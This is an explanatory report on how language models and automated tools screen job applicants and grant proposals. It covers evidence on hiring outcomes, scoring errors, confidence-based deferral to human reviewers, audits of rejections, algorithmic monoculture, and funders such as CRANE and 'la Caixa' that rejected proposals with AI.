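In the assisted group, evaluators first graded each answer themselves. They then saw GPT-4's grade, in half the cases with its reasons, and entered a final grade. Where the two had disagreed, the final grade still differed from GPT-4's 81% of the time. Evaluators were much more willing to lower a grade than to raise one, overriding 87% of the suggestions to go higher but only 45% of the suggestions to go lower. As a result, the assisted group kept most of the human group's strictness, which is probably the main reason it hired only a few more people than the human group did. Grading with the assistant took 13% to 17% longer.

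Some of the resistance concerned essays that applicants had written with AI. A detection program classified 45% of the answers as AI-written, and almost a third of applicants had apparently used AI for the whole application. When the researchers tried the program on essays from 2022, before ChatGPT existed, it classified none of them as AI-written.

People scored AI-written answers about 0.28 points higher than other answers, while GPT-4 scored them about 0.45 points higher. The advantage people gave AI-written answers shrank as they read more applications, although the criteria didn't mention AI use. People also overrode GPT-4's suggestions more often when an answer was AI-written.

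That scepticism seems to have led the organisation to miss good candidates. In the assisted group, about 16% of applicants with wholly AI-written applications received an offer, compared with 29% of the others. In the group where GPT-4 decided alone, the figures were about 43% and 37%. Applicants chose whether to use AI, so these comparisons can't show how using it affects an applicant's chances. But they give no sign that applicants who used it did worse when later assessed.

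Whether AI-written text makes screening harder may depend on whom it helps most. *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* found that when AI helps weak candidates more than strong ones, evaluators have more trouble telling them apart. But for people from non-English-speaking countries, AI helped experts more than non-experts, and screening became more accurate. Something similar could have happened in Ghana, where English is the official language but few people speak it as their first language.

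Awuah and colleagues used GPT-4 when it was new, and it is now more than three years old. Using a newer model wouldn't necessarily have led to more hires. The researchers later had three other models grade the same essays, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro gave an average of only 3.07. With a cut-off of 18, its grades would probably have led to far fewer invitations than GPT-4's, and much of the gain could have disappeared.

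### Recorded interviews and later jobs

In *A Brave New World of Hiring*, a Monash University working paper, Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) followed applicants into the wider labour market. They advertised three kinds of technology job in the United States and asked most applicants to record answers to five interview questions. Four professional recruiters and a widely used commercial tool then scored 1,019 completed interviews on the same criteria.

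The tool uses RoBERTa, an older kind of language model, to turn a transcript into numbers, and then a regression formula to turn the numbers into a score. The company fitted the formula to experts' ratings from more than 125,000 interview evaluations, with two or three experts rating each answer. Unlike the large language models discussed so far, the tool doesn't write text or take instructions in a prompt, so the study is evidence about automated scoring in general, and only indirectly about asking a model such as GPT-4 to rate an applicant.

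About a year later, the researchers searched LinkedIn for all the applicants, whatever their scores, and found roughly 80% of them. Searching for everyone largely avoided the problem of seeing outcomes only for those who were selected. The table shows how much the chance of each outcome changed when a score was one standard deviation higher.

| Outcome | Tool's score | Recruiter's score |
|---|---|---|
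| New job or role | +7.2 points | +3.9 points |
| Employed, if previously unemployed | +7.9 points | +1.2 points |
| Senior position | +6.1 points | −1.2 points |

Avery and colleagues conclude that the tool predicts success substantially better than the recruiters, but the evidence is weaker than this conclusion suggests for the two outcomes they registered in advance, a new job and a move out of unemployment. When they entered both scores together, the difference between the tool and the recruiters was significant only at the 10% level. The difference was clearer for seniority, but they added that outcome later, and it may largely reflect the past, since someone who was already a manager when applying could still be one. After they adjusted for experience, education and employment status, the link between the tool's score and seniority was significant only at the 10% level.

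Neither the tool nor the recruiters predicted well who would find a new job or role. The tool's scores explained 2% of the variation in this outcome, and the recruiters' explained 0.6%. Applicants whose tool scores were one standard deviation above average had about a 51% chance of a new job or role, compared with 37% for those one standard deviation below. A difference of this size could be useful for ranking thousands of people, but it is a poor basis for a firm conclusion about any one of them.

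The recruiters had more information than the tool, because they heard or saw the applicants while the tool had only transcripts. But the tool was usually compared with a single recruiter, whose rating is noisier than an average of several. On 100 interviews that all four recruiters scored, their ratings had a correlation of 0.66. Averaging four such ratings should raise the 3.9 points in the table to about 4.5, which is still below the tool's 7.2, so noise in individual ratings explains only part of the gap.

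Avery and colleagues looked for other causes in the recruiters' habits. The recruiters' scores were relatively low in the late morning, then rose around midday and again in the evening. Scores given later in the day predicted new jobs less well. Recruiters' scores for later questions also closely followed their score for the first one, with correlations above 0.8, compared with about 0.5 for the tool. Avery and colleagues attribute this to anchoring, in which first impressions influence later judgements. The later answers improved the tool's predictions but added almost nothing to the recruiters'. This fits anchoring better than the other possible explanation for the high correlations, that recruiters correctly recognised strong candidates early.

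### Differences by sex and ethnicity

The tool scored women 0.19 standard deviations higher than the recruiters did, and men 0.15 lower. It scored applicants from under-represented minorities, mostly Black and Hispanic people, 0.21 higher than the recruiters did, and White and Asian applicants 0.12 lower.

| Group | All completed interviews | Tool's top quarter | Recruiters' top quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
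| Men | 59% | 48% | 63% |
| Under-represented minorities | 32% | 37% | 30% |

The recruiters' shortlist was closer to the make-up of the pool, but it wasn't necessarily fairer. Women were less likely than men to complete a recorded interview, so those who did may have been unusually strong or determined.

Avery and colleagues also checked whether the scores predicted a new job equally well for each group, and found no difference by sex or ethnicity. This check can't rule out that the scores were too high or too low for a whole group, because a tool that gave every woman half a point too much would still rank women correctly among themselves. To detect such a bias, researchers would have to compare how often men and women with the same score found new jobs. Even then, discrimination by other employers could make accurately scored women look overrated.

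### What these outcomes measure

Getting a job elsewhere depends on another recruiter's decision, so the Monash study partly tests how well one judgement of an applicant predicts later ones. That decision may also depend on the tool, because more than 60% of the Fortune 100, a list of the largest American companies, used the tool's platform at the time. If the same tool screened some of these applicants for other jobs, its scores would partly predict its own decisions. A change of job is also an ambiguous sign of quality, because good employees often stay where they are and people sometimes have to leave a job they do badly.

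The Ghanaian outcome has a similar weakness. The assessment day was much longer than the essays and included a mock lesson, but it still ended in a human judgement, and whether applicants accept an offer depends on their other options. Awuah and colleagues did not measure how well the new teachers taught. They also warn that results might differ where interviews cost more. GPT-4 invited 33 more people per 100 applicants, which led to 11 more hires. This is worthwhile only if assessment days are cheap or unfilled posts are expensive.

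Each study covers one setting, and neither tested a current language model. Tests of newer models tend to use constructed cases instead, as Roy and colleagues did with 210 CVs for 14 jobs in India. They do so because large collections of CVs with a known correct ranking are hard to obtain and models may already have seen the available ones in training, as Castleman (2026) explains in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*. Using constructed CVs, Castleman found that many models did not consistently choose the better-qualified candidate and often picked a winner between two equally qualified ones.

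An employer could test whether a model selects better workers than a recruiter does by randomly assigning its applicants to be scored by one or the other, then tracking how those hired perform. If 15% of applicants become successful employees under the present system, detecting a rise to 26% would take about 200 applicants in each group, roughly the size of the Ghanaian groups. Detecting a rise to 20% would take about 900 in each group.

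## How scoring errors become wrong decisions

Measuring outcomes takes hundreds of applicants and a long wait. An employer can tell much sooner which of a model's errors would lead to wrong decisions, because that depends on the decision rule as well as the error.

### Four errors under two rules

Suppose eight applicants, A to H, want the same job and we know their true quality, which a real employer doesn't. Anyone whose true quality is at least 3.5 on the 1–5 scale could do the job, so A, B and C qualify. The employer could invite either everyone who scores at least 3.5 or the three highest scorers. With correct scores, both rules select A, B and C. Each of the other columns adds one kind of error. All the numbers are invented.

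| Applicant | True quality | Uniform inflation | Compression | Disagreement | Noise, one run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.3 | 5.0 | 3.5 | 4.3 | 4.0 |
| B | 4.0 | 4.7 | 3.4 | 4.0 | 3.4 |
| C | 3.7 | 4.4 | 3.3 | 3.1 | 4.0 |
| D | 3.2 | 3.9 | 3.1 | 3.8 | 3.6 |
| E | 2.9 | 3.6 | 3.0 | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| F | 2.4 | 3.1 | 2.8 | 2.4 | 2.9 |
| G | 2.0 | 2.7 | 2.6 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| H | 1.5 | 2.2 | 2.4 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
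| **Score at least 3.5** | A, B, C | A, B, C, D, E | A | A, B, D | A, C, D |
| **Top three** | A, B, C | A, B, C | A, B, C | A, B, D | A, C, D |

Uniform inflation adds 0.7 points to every score, so the top three are still correct, but D and E now pass the cut-off. Raising the cut-off to 4.2 would correct this, though only for this model. A model that scored everyone 0.7 points too low would pass only A.

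Compression here moves every score 60% of the way towards 3. Only A reaches the cut-off, so the employer loses B and C. With a cut-off of 2.5, compression would instead let in F and G, whose true quality is below 2.5. The three highest scorers are still the right ones, but only because this model reports decimals. If it rounded to whole numbers, A would get a 4, B to G would all get a 3, and H would get a 2. The employer would then have to fill two places from six tied applicants, and a random draw would pick both B and C only one time in 15.

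Scores correctly shrunk toward the average have the same effect at a cut-off. Suppose applicants average 3.0, the cut-off is 3.5, and a short file has a reliability of 0.5. An applicant whose file looks like a 3.9 gets a best estimate of 3.45 and fails. The estimate is sound, since slightly more than half of such applicants really are below 3.5. But an employer that applies the cut-off to short files will reject many good applicants because their files contain too little information to show how good they are.

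Shrinkage can change the ranking if some files are shorter than others. If C's file indicates a score of 3.7 with a reliability of only 0.25, the best estimate for C is 3.18. D, with a complete file and a score of 3.2, would then take the third place.

In the disagreement column, the model overrates D by 0.6, perhaps because of its polished wording, and underrates C by the same amount. The average score and six of the eight individual scores are right, but D takes C's place under both rules. Neither moving the cut-off nor running the model again fixes this.

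Roy and colleagues put different Indian names on identical CVs and found no significant difference between surname groups in scores or shortlisting. Yet when a CV for an IT job lacked two required qualifications, GPT-OSS-120B scored it 78 under the name Pooja Duraisamy and 55 under the name Pooja Nadar. The model's shortlisting cut-off was about 73, so only the first would pass. The researchers picked this pair after seeing the results, so such gaps may be rare, and this one could be noise rather than a consistent difference.

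In this run, noise also makes D replace B, a better applicant. Another run would produce different mistakes. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, the cut-off rejects C in 34% of single runs and passes D in 27%. Averaging ten runs lowers these figures to 10% and 3%. The top-three rule doesn't protect against noise either, because D outscores C in about 24% of single runs.

An employer could have the model rank applicants directly instead of scoring them, but larger models also show the order effects that Yu and colleagues found in small ones. All four models that Roy and colleagues tested chose the stronger of two CVs more often when it was listed second. When it was listed first, Nemotron-3-Ultra and DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose it less than half the time. In lists of four, the strongest CV did best when it was listed last.

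### 959 grant proposals

*Recall, Risk, and Governance in Automated Proposal Screening for Research Funding* (Nagarajappa, Koley and colleagues, 2026) counted such mistakes among 959 proposals submitted to an Indian national funding programme. A screening committee had sent 323 to peer review and rejected the other 636. The researchers compared its choices with those of a language model and of a much simpler method that looked for keywords people had listed to reflect the programme's priorities.

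| | Language model | Keyword method |
|---|---|---|
| Committee's choices kept | 148 (45.8%) | 255 (79.0%) |
| Committee's choices lost | 175 | 68 |
| Committee's rejections passed | 96 | 115 |
| Overall accuracy | 71.7% | 80.9% |

The model was 72% accurate, but rejecting every proposal would have been 66% accurate. Accuracy gives equal weight to losing a proposal the committee chose and to peer-reviewing one it did not choose, so Nagarajappa and colleagues focus on recall, the share of the committee's choices that a method keeps.

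The model was stricter than the keyword method, passing 244 proposals against 370, but strictness explains only part of the gap. If the model had passed another 126 proposals, 107 of them (85%) would have had to be committee choices for it to match the keyword method. Only 61% of the proposals it did pass were committee choices. Its mistakes also went in both directions, so they look more like disagreement with the committee than uniform strictness.

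The model was asked only whether a proposal's stated objectives fitted a set of themes, not how good the research was. Fixed rules then excluded any proposal containing certain out-of-scope phrases. The paper doesn't separate the rules' rejections from the model's, so some of the 175 losses may be due to the rules. It also doesn't name the model, and a different model or a less conservative prompt might have done much better.

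The committee's choice is also an imperfect standard. It shows which proposals the committee wanted reviewed, not which research would have succeeded, and the committee may have considered things that the objectives don't mention. The people who wrote the keyword lists knew that the programme preferred policy research to technology, which may have helped the keyword method agree with the committee. The paper mentions no separate set of proposals for testing the lists, so the lists' advantage might shrink on a new call. The study is good evidence that this system was unfit to reject proposals alone, but weak evidence about language models in general.

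### Why wrongful rejections stay hidden

Peer reviewers will probably notice if a screening method passes a weak proposal, but nobody rereads a strong proposal that it rejects. The same problem arises in hiring. With the scores in the disagreement column, the employer interviews A, B and D, finds that D is weak, and concludes that the model is right two times out of three. The employer never learns that C was good, and may then raise the cut-off to avoid more applicants like D. That would lead it to reject more good applicants, again without finding out.

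According to IT Brew's *How to ensure AI tools aren’t filtering out good IT candidates*, only 21% of recruiters in a 2026 survey by the hiring platform Greenhouse were "very confident" that their systems weren't rejecting qualified people. The consultancy West Monroe tested an AI tool for finding candidates by running it alongside its own manual selection for six months. The tool left out people whom the staff preferred, and the firm had the vendor adjust it. The staff may not have been right, but without the parallel test the firm would have had no sign of a problem.

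### When to send a case to a person

If a recruiter rereads every application the model would reject, the employer loses the time the model was supposed to save. Whether an application deserves a second look depends on four quantities: the chance $p$ that an applicant the model would reject is actually good, the value $V$ lost by rejecting a good applicant, the chance $r$ that a reviewer overturns the rejection of a good applicant, and the cost $c$ of the review.

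Accepting the model's rejection has an expected loss of $p \times V$. With a review, the employer pays $c$ and still loses the good applicants that the reviewer misses, for an expected total of $c + p \times (1 - r) \times V$. The review is worthwhile when this total is smaller, which simplifies to

$$p \times r \times V > c.$$

Suppose a review takes ten minutes of a recruiter's time and costs €7, a reviewer rescues 70% of good applicants, and one more good applicant at the interview stage is worth €100 to the employer. An applicant with a 40% chance of being good is then worth reviewing, since $0.4 \times 0.7 \times 100 = 28$ euros. An applicant with a 5% chance isn't, since the expected benefit is only €3.50. The dividing line is $7 / (0.7 \times 100) = 10\%$. It moves a lot when the circumstances change:

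| Situation | Value of a good applicant | Chance of rescue | Cost of review | Review if the chance of being good exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary post | €100 | 0.7 | €7 | 10% |
| Post that is hard to fill | €1,000 | 0.7 | €7 | 1% |
| Reviewer mostly follows the model | €100 | 0.2 | €7 | 35% |
| Reviewer telephones the applicant | €100 | 0.9 | €21 | 23% |

These values count only the employer's gains and losses. A rejected applicant loses a chance at a job, even if the employer loses nothing because it has plenty of other good candidates. Counting the applicant's loss as well would justify more reviews.

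The third row describes a real risk. Roy and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model's biased recommendations changed CV reviewers' decisions. Reviewers can't defer to a model's score if they don't see it. They can also do harm by ignoring good advice. In Ghana, human overrides removed most of the gain from GPT-4's grades.

The formula leaves out the chance that a reviewer passes a bad applicant. If reviewers pass 20% of bad applicants and each costs €20 at the next stage, the dividing line for the ordinary post rises from 10% to about 15%.

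Finding $p$ requires the score's uncertainty as well as the score. Suppose two applicants both score 3.0 and the cut-off is 3.5. One has a full file, so the estimate has a standard deviation of 0.3, and the chance that this applicant's true quality reaches 3.5 is about 5%. The other has a short file and a standard deviation of 0.8, which makes the chance about 27%. Only the second is worth reviewing at the 10% line. However, a reviewer who reads the same short file will also arrive at about 3.0, so the chance that the review reverses the rejection is close to zero. Sending a short file to a person helps only if that person can find out more, for example by asking the applicant.

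### Using the model's stated confidence

One way to estimate $p$ is to ask the model for its confidence in each decision. A stated confidence of 95% that a rejection is right implies a $p$ of 5%, but only if 95% of the rejections made with that confidence are right.

*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions, including some that nobody could answer without having been at a certain place. The score was the average squared gap between the stated probability and the result (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), so lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about the same as the one human tester, at 0.105. Five of the 15 models did worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random and always claiming 25% confidence.

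Stated confidence is less useful in grading, which is closer to judging applications. Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?*, had seven open models decide whether students' science answers met a criterion. Asking the models for their confidence gave more accurate probabilities than running them five times and counting the votes, or using the probabilities they assigned to "yes" and "no". But the best-calibrated model, GPT-OSS-120B, gave a correct verdict higher confidence than a wrong one in only about 67% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Of the stated confidences and "yes" and "no" probabilities combined, 86% were above 0.8.

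*Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) evaluates a deferral system by its coverage, the share of cases that the model decides itself, and its risk, the share of those that it gets wrong. When Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues limited the risk to 10%, the larger models could decide on average 31% of the verdicts in one collection of short answers, 17% in another, and 4% for long chemistry answers. Teachers would still have had to do most of the grading. An employer should also calculate risk separately for rejections, because the overall risk can be low even when most of the errors are rejections of suitable applicants.

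More capable models can still be confidently wrong. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other models choose the better of two responses. GPT-6 Astra stated a confidence of at least 0.9 in 25% to 41% of its wrong choices. Every language model they tested was confident but did little better than chance on long prose without a reference to check it against, and application letters are usually prose of this kind.

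Models may contain better information about their own errors than their stated confidence reflects. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found an internal signal that tracked models' accuracy well but was almost unrelated to the confidence they stated.

Models also can't be relied on to defer by themselves. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, let models answer or abstain, with one point for a right answer, none for abstaining and a penalty of $\lambda$ points for a wrong answer. Answering pays only if the confidence is at least

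$$\frac{\lambda}{1 + \lambda},$$

which is 91% for a penalty of 10. The models almost never abstained, even with a penalty of 100. When the researchers applied the formula to the models' stated confidence themselves, results on a very hard set of questions improved for all ten models. They were still below zero, which is what a model would have scored by never answering, so the stated confidence was too high even for this use.

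Confidence can still help to sort cases. In *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026), models forecast football results, and accuracy rose from 49.8% for the forecasts with the lowest relative confidence to 73.1% for those with the highest, although the confidence figures weren't accurate probabilities. An employer can estimate how often a model is wrong at different confidence levels by checking some of its decisions. Suppose recruiters reread 400 of the model's rejections. Of the 300 candidates rejected with confidence of at least 0.9, they would have kept 9, or 3%. Of the other 100, they would have kept 15, or 15%. If the dividing line is a 10% chance that recruiters would have kept the candidate, the employer should send future rejections with confidence below 0.9 to a person and let the others stand.

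Grading systems that refer uncertain cases to a second evaluator can handle many cases themselves. *CHiL(L)Grader* (Raikote, Randl and colleagues, 2026) corrected a model's confidence after training, sent uncertain answers to teachers, and trained the model on their corrections. The model graded 35% to 65% of short answers by itself while agreeing closely with human grades. Li and colleagues combined Jev, the classifier-like model, with GPT-6 Astra, which took over when Jev was unsure. On 1,610 pairs, the combination was 0.9 points more accurate than GPT-6 Astra alone and cost 41% as much. These pairs had known answers, and the second evaluator was another model, so the result doesn't show that people would correct errors about applicants equally well.

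A threshold based on few cases can easily be wrong. Li and colleagues found that choosing the threshold that looked best on about 100 checked cases carried a 45% risk of losing more than two points of accuracy. Requiring the cautious end of the confidence interval to meet the target cut that risk to about 5%.

### Auditing the rejections

A deferral rule misses applicants whom the model wrongly rejects with high confidence. To estimate how many there are, the employer can have recruiters read a random sample of all the model's rejections.

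Suppose they read 300 and would have kept none. If a share $e$ of all rejections were wrong, the chance of finding none in 300 would be $(1 - e)^{300}$. This falls to 5% when

$$e = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.0099,$$

so the employer can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of its rejections are wrong. A convenient approximation is to divide 3 by the number of files. If the recruiters find one wrongful rejection among the 300, the upper limit is about 1.6%, and if they find three, it is about 2.6%. At €7 a file, the audit costs €2,100.

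A model can turn away too many good applicants even when only 1% of its rejections are wrong. If an employer uses it to reject 1,600 of 2,000 applicants, 1% is 16 people. If only 100 of the 2,000 were good, the model has rejected 16% of them. The employer therefore needs to compare wrongful rejections with the number of good applicants as well as with total rejections.

Serious problems can be found by checking far fewer files. In the grant study, the committee chose 175 of the 715 applications that the model rejected, or 24%. A random sample of 20 rejections would have had about a 0.4% chance of including none of those 175.

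This calculation assumes that recruiters recognise every good applicant. If they recognise only 70%, finding none in a sample of 300 rejections puts the upper limit on the share of good applicants in the pile at about 1.4%, rather than 1%. Recruiters should also read the rejections mixed with passed files and without the model's scores, since they may expect to find nothing if they know the model rejected everyone in the pile. Rereading only the rejections just below the cut-off would probably find more mistakes per hour, but it wouldn't give a limit for the whole pile.

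### Rejection by the same tool everywhere

If a model consistently underrates a good applicant, applying to another employer that uses the same model in the same way doesn't give them a fresh chance, as it would if the first rejection had been due to noise. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) predicted that shared components in hiring software would lead to the same people being rejected everywhere.

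*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) examines 4.2 million applications that 3.4 million people made to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. All the employers used a screening tool from the vendor pymetrics. Applicants play 12 or 16 short online games that measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed, and a classifier compares their results with those of at least 50 current employees in the job. The tool isn't a language model and doesn't read CVs. Applicants who score below 0.5 get a "do not recommend", which the researchers treat as a rejection because employers with thousands of applicants rarely consider those applicants further.

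The tool rejected 10% of people who applied for four positions from all four, and 4% of those who applied for ten from all ten. If its decisions had been independent, its average rejection rate of 41.8% per application would give roughly 3% for four positions and 0.02% for ten. The observed rates were also significantly higher than the researchers' more careful baseline, which uses each position's own rejection rate.

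Repeated rejection doesn't prove that the tool was wrong, because perfectly accurate evaluators would also repeatedly reject the same weak applicants. Bommasani and colleagues had no measure of applicants' quality. They argue that the pattern is specific to algorithmic hiring, because employers' responses to 83,000 invented applications in an earlier experiment looked independent of one another. But the experimenters had made those applications about equally attractive, so there were few weak applicants for employers to agree on. The comparison therefore can't distinguish shared errors from shared correct judgements.

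The tool does make errors persist, because it stores an applicant's game results and reuses them for 330 days. One bad session counts against every application in that time, so an error that would otherwise vary randomly between applications stays fixed. Forty-two of the classifiers also served more than one company.

Applying more widely lowers an applicant's risk of being rejected everywhere. In a simulation with 939 applicants and 495 classifiers, at least 52 classifiers recommended each applicant. But when the simulation limited applicants to jobs related to those they had actually applied for, they needed 25 applications to bring the risk of rejection everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

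*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) objects that a candidate rejected by one firm won't necessarily be rejected by all, because firms that share a ranking hire its top candidates and the others move up. Whether this helps lower-ranked candidates depends on the decision rule. In the disagreement column of the invented pool, the model ranks C fourth. If four employers use that ranking and each hires one person, C gets the fourth job. If they all use a cut-off score of 3.5 for interviews, C gets no interviews. The pymetrics tool used a cut-off, so the objection applies less to it.

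The same data show that an audit should examine each job separately. Across all positions, Black applicants were recommended at 90% of the rate for White applicants, and American guidelines call for scrutiny only below 80%. But in 10.6% of positions the figure was significantly below 80%, and those positions received about a quarter of Black applicants' applications. An employer that uses one model to screen for many jobs could likewise find few wrongful rejections in a pooled sample even if the model performs badly for one of those jobs.

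## Rejecting applicants without human review: deployments and rules

In the summer of 2026, CRANE, a British network of cyber security researchers, let an AI tool reject half of the proposals for its grants before anyone had read them. Oxford University's Department of Computer Science leads the network with £6 million from EPSRC, according to ITPro's *New research network launched to bolster UK's cybersecurity*. EPSRC is part of UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the country's main public funder of research.

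### Half the proposals in one call

In June, CRANE (2026) invited its members to propose projects lasting up to nine months. It had about £580,000 to distribute in grants of up to £50,000. Proposals could run to 4,000 words and were due by 31 July, and CRANE expected to announce the results by 11 September. One suggested topic was how to avoid automation bias (trusting a machine's output too readily) and "maintain meaningful human control".

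CRANE warned in its call document that it might use AI tools "in initial assessment of proposals". It also promised that reviewers would be accountable for their reviews and that the members of an award panel would decide the final ranking. Neither promise covers a proposal that a tool rejects at the first stage, because nobody reviews it and the panel doesn't rank it. CRANE could therefore keep both promises and still reject half of its applicants without any human judgement, although an applicant could easily take the promises to mean that a person would read every proposal.

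On 25 September, Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026) revealed the AI-only rejections, and academics expressed dismay. Ten days later, CRANE committed to reviewing all applications again, as Times Higher Education's *Grant proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’ to be reassessed* (2026) reported. In early December, CRANE's *Calls and Funding* page listed the call as closed and gave no outcome of the reassessment, although the projects were supposed to start between October and December.

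The call document did not name an AI system, describe a test of one or offer an appeal. The second review could partly replace the missing test if the new reviewers don't know which proposals the tool rejected. CRANE could then count how many of the winners come from the rejected half. With a dozen grants, a tool that rejected proposals at random would have removed six winners on average, and three or fewer about 7% of the time. Even a fairly good result for the tool would therefore be weak evidence that it worked.

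### Two readers for every rejection

The "la Caixa" Foundation in Barcelona has people check its AI system's rejections. The system screens proposals for biomedical grants of up to €1 million over three years. It consists of three algorithms, which the foundation trained on successful applications from earlier years. Nature's *When AI rejects your grant proposal* gives the figures for the 2025 round:

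| Stage | Proposals |
|---|---|
| Submitted | 714 |
| Flagged by the algorithms as having little chance | 122 |
| Rescued by two human reviewers | 46 |
| Rejected after the human check | 76 |
| Sent to specialists for peer review | 638 |
| Funded | 34 |

The two reviewers overruled the algorithms on 38% of the flagged proposals. Without this review, the foundation would have rejected 46 proposals that the reviewers thought deserved a full assessment. This is good evidence that the algorithms shouldn't reject proposals alone, at least by the reviewers' standards.

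The reviewers checked only the flagged proposals, not the 592 others, most of which also failed later, so the 38% rescue rate doesn't measure how often the algorithms are wrong overall. To find out whether the flags identify weak proposals, the foundation would have to give the same two reviewers some unflagged proposals as well. If they passed 95% of those, the flags would be picking out weak proposals fairly well, but if they passed only 40%, the flags would be almost useless.

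Being rescued also didn't guarantee funding. The specialists' review led to funding for 5.3% of the proposals they received, and at that rate two or three of the 46 rescued proposals would be expected to win. Even if rescued proposals were as good as the rest, there would be about an 8% chance that none won, so that result alone wouldn't show that the algorithms' doubts were justified.

Nobody can check the 76 rejections this way, because those proposals never reached the specialists. The figures don't establish that the rejected proposals had "no chance of being finally selected", as Bouzón-Arnáiz, who speaks for the foundation, says in Nature's report. With so few grants, even 76 proposals chosen at random would contain only about four winners, so the foundation could lose several good projects without noticing. The algorithms may also have learned to favour proposals that resemble past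 winners, which would put unusual ones at a disadvantage.

The check also uses some of the time the system saves. If each rejected proposal would otherwise have gone to three specialists, the system saved 228 specialist reviews but required 244 readings by the two checkers. The system is still worthwhile if checking is much quicker than reviewing, or if checkers are easier to find than specialists.

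### How far a weak ranking can safely cut

CRANE's tool rejected half of the proposals, while the algorithms at "la Caixa" flagged about a sixth. The size of this share matters a great deal when a model ranks proposals only slightly better than chance.

*Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* compared six small and medium-sized open models with reviewers and panel members on 2,267 applications to two British research councils within UKRI. The best model, Gemma 3 27B, scored each proposal ten times with differently worded prompts. The average of those ten scores had a mean rank correlation of 0.26 with the average reviewer score.

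If both sets of scores roughly follow normal distributions, we can calculate how many of the best proposals such a model would reject. The table shows the share it would reject of the 5% that reviewers rate highest. "la Caixa" funds close to 5% of applications.

| Model's rank correlation with reviewers | Model rejects the lowest 17% | Model rejects the lowest half |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (random rejection) | 17% | 50% |
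| 0.26 | 6% | 28% |
| 0.50 | 1% | 11% |

So a model like Gemma could reject the lowest sixth of proposals and lose few of the top ones, but if it rejected half, it would lose more than a quarter of the top ones. CRANE may have used a better model, and reviewers' favourites aren't always the best research. Still, rejecting half of the applicants requires a far more accurate ranking than removing the obvious failures.

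Individual reviewers don't rank proposals much better than Gemma does. Two reviewers' scores for the same proposal had a mean correlation of 0.24, while Gemma's scores had a correlation of 0.19 with a single reviewer's. Gemma received only the sections on the project's vision and approach, without the budget or the team's qualifications, so it might do better with the full proposal.

The gap is wider for panel members, whose scores correlated at 0.38 with one another's and 0.14 with Gemma's. This comparison puts the model at a disadvantage because panel members see the reviewers' scores and comments before giving their own, which probably brings their scores closer together. They also score mostly proposals that reviewers have already rated well, which are harder to tell apart.

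In all four calls, every model scored proposals higher on average than the reviewers did, and almost every model's scores varied less. In the first EPSRC call, Gemma averaged 4.70 out of 6 with a standard deviation of 0.29, compared with 4.37 and 0.82 for the reviewers. If the scores are roughly normal, a cut-off of 4 would reject about a third of the proposals on the reviewers' scores but fewer than 1% on Gemma's. A funder using such a model should therefore use its ranking and ignore its scores.

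The study concludes that the models are too weak to replace experts at the final panel stage, but might help to find the weakest proposals for desk rejection or replace one of several reviewers. Replacing one reviewer is safer because the others can outvote a model that misjudges a proposal, whereas a desk rejection is final unless a person checks it.

UKRI has planned a more cautious test, in which nobody loses a grant. In September 2026 it announced eight measures to speed up its grant decisions, including a trial that compares what AI "would have concluded from past applications" with the decisions people made. The trial can only measure how well AI reproduces those decisions, including any mistakes in them. It would be most useful if it reported how many funded proposals the AI would have rejected when screening out different shares of applications, as well as its overall accuracy.

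### The case for letting a model reject

Funders are interested in automatic rejection mainly because they can't keep up with applications. *Responsible AI to Accelerate Research Funding*, Stanford Impact Labs' account of learning to use AI as a grant-maker, reports that some funders receive more than 100 proposals per award. Applications to UKRI have grown by more than 80% in seven years while the number of grants has halved, according to Chemistry World's *UKRI opens up grant proposal data to explore using AI*. An average applicant's chance of success has therefore fallen by more than 70%. At other funders, growth in applications ranged from 14% for the British Academy's postdoctoral fellowships to 142% for the EU's Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowships.

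James Wilsdon, who directs the Research on Research Institute, attributes much of this growth to generative AI, because the sharp increases began soon after ChatGPT launched. In the institute's *Could agentic AI topple grant-funding systems?*, he predicts that newer systems will push numbers up further. The timing doesn't prove that AI was the cause, and Wilsdon and his co-author Geraint Rees of University College London concede that nobody can yet pinpoint its effect, according to Times Higher Education's *Research funders ‘flooded with AI-assisted applications’*. In *The challenges of grant assessment reform*, Salmon (2026) also cites tighter finances, which put researchers under more pressure to win grants.

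Rees expects a different kind of problem once AI agents can write and submit whole applications. "The marginal cost of producing an application falls to zero," he says in Times Higher Education's *New AI agents pose ‘existential threat’ to how grants are awarded*. If applying takes no effort but each application still takes a specialist's time, no funder will have enough specialists to read them all. Rees and Wilsdon want funders to use AI themselves to review and shortlist applications.

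*AI assisted prescreening of biomedical research proposals*, which describes the pilot at "la Caixa", cites an estimate that researchers in the United States, Britain and China spend time worth over $2 billion a year on peer review. Bouzón-Arnáiz says good reviewers are hard to find and refuse when the workload is too heavy. Slow decisions also hurt applicants, and UKRI wants to cut its processing times by at least half by 2031.

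Supporters also doubt that human review is good enough to insist on keeping. Petr Knoth, one of the researchers behind the Gemma study, argues in KMi's *SKM nets UKRI grant to put AI in the grant-review driving seat* that tired reviewers often produce lottery-like outcomes. The correlation of 0.24 between reviewers supports his claim. *Breaking the gatekeepers* (2025) argues that AI could also weaken a system that favours senior investigators over younger ones and new ideas, but a model that learns from that system's past winners could just as easily preserve the preference.

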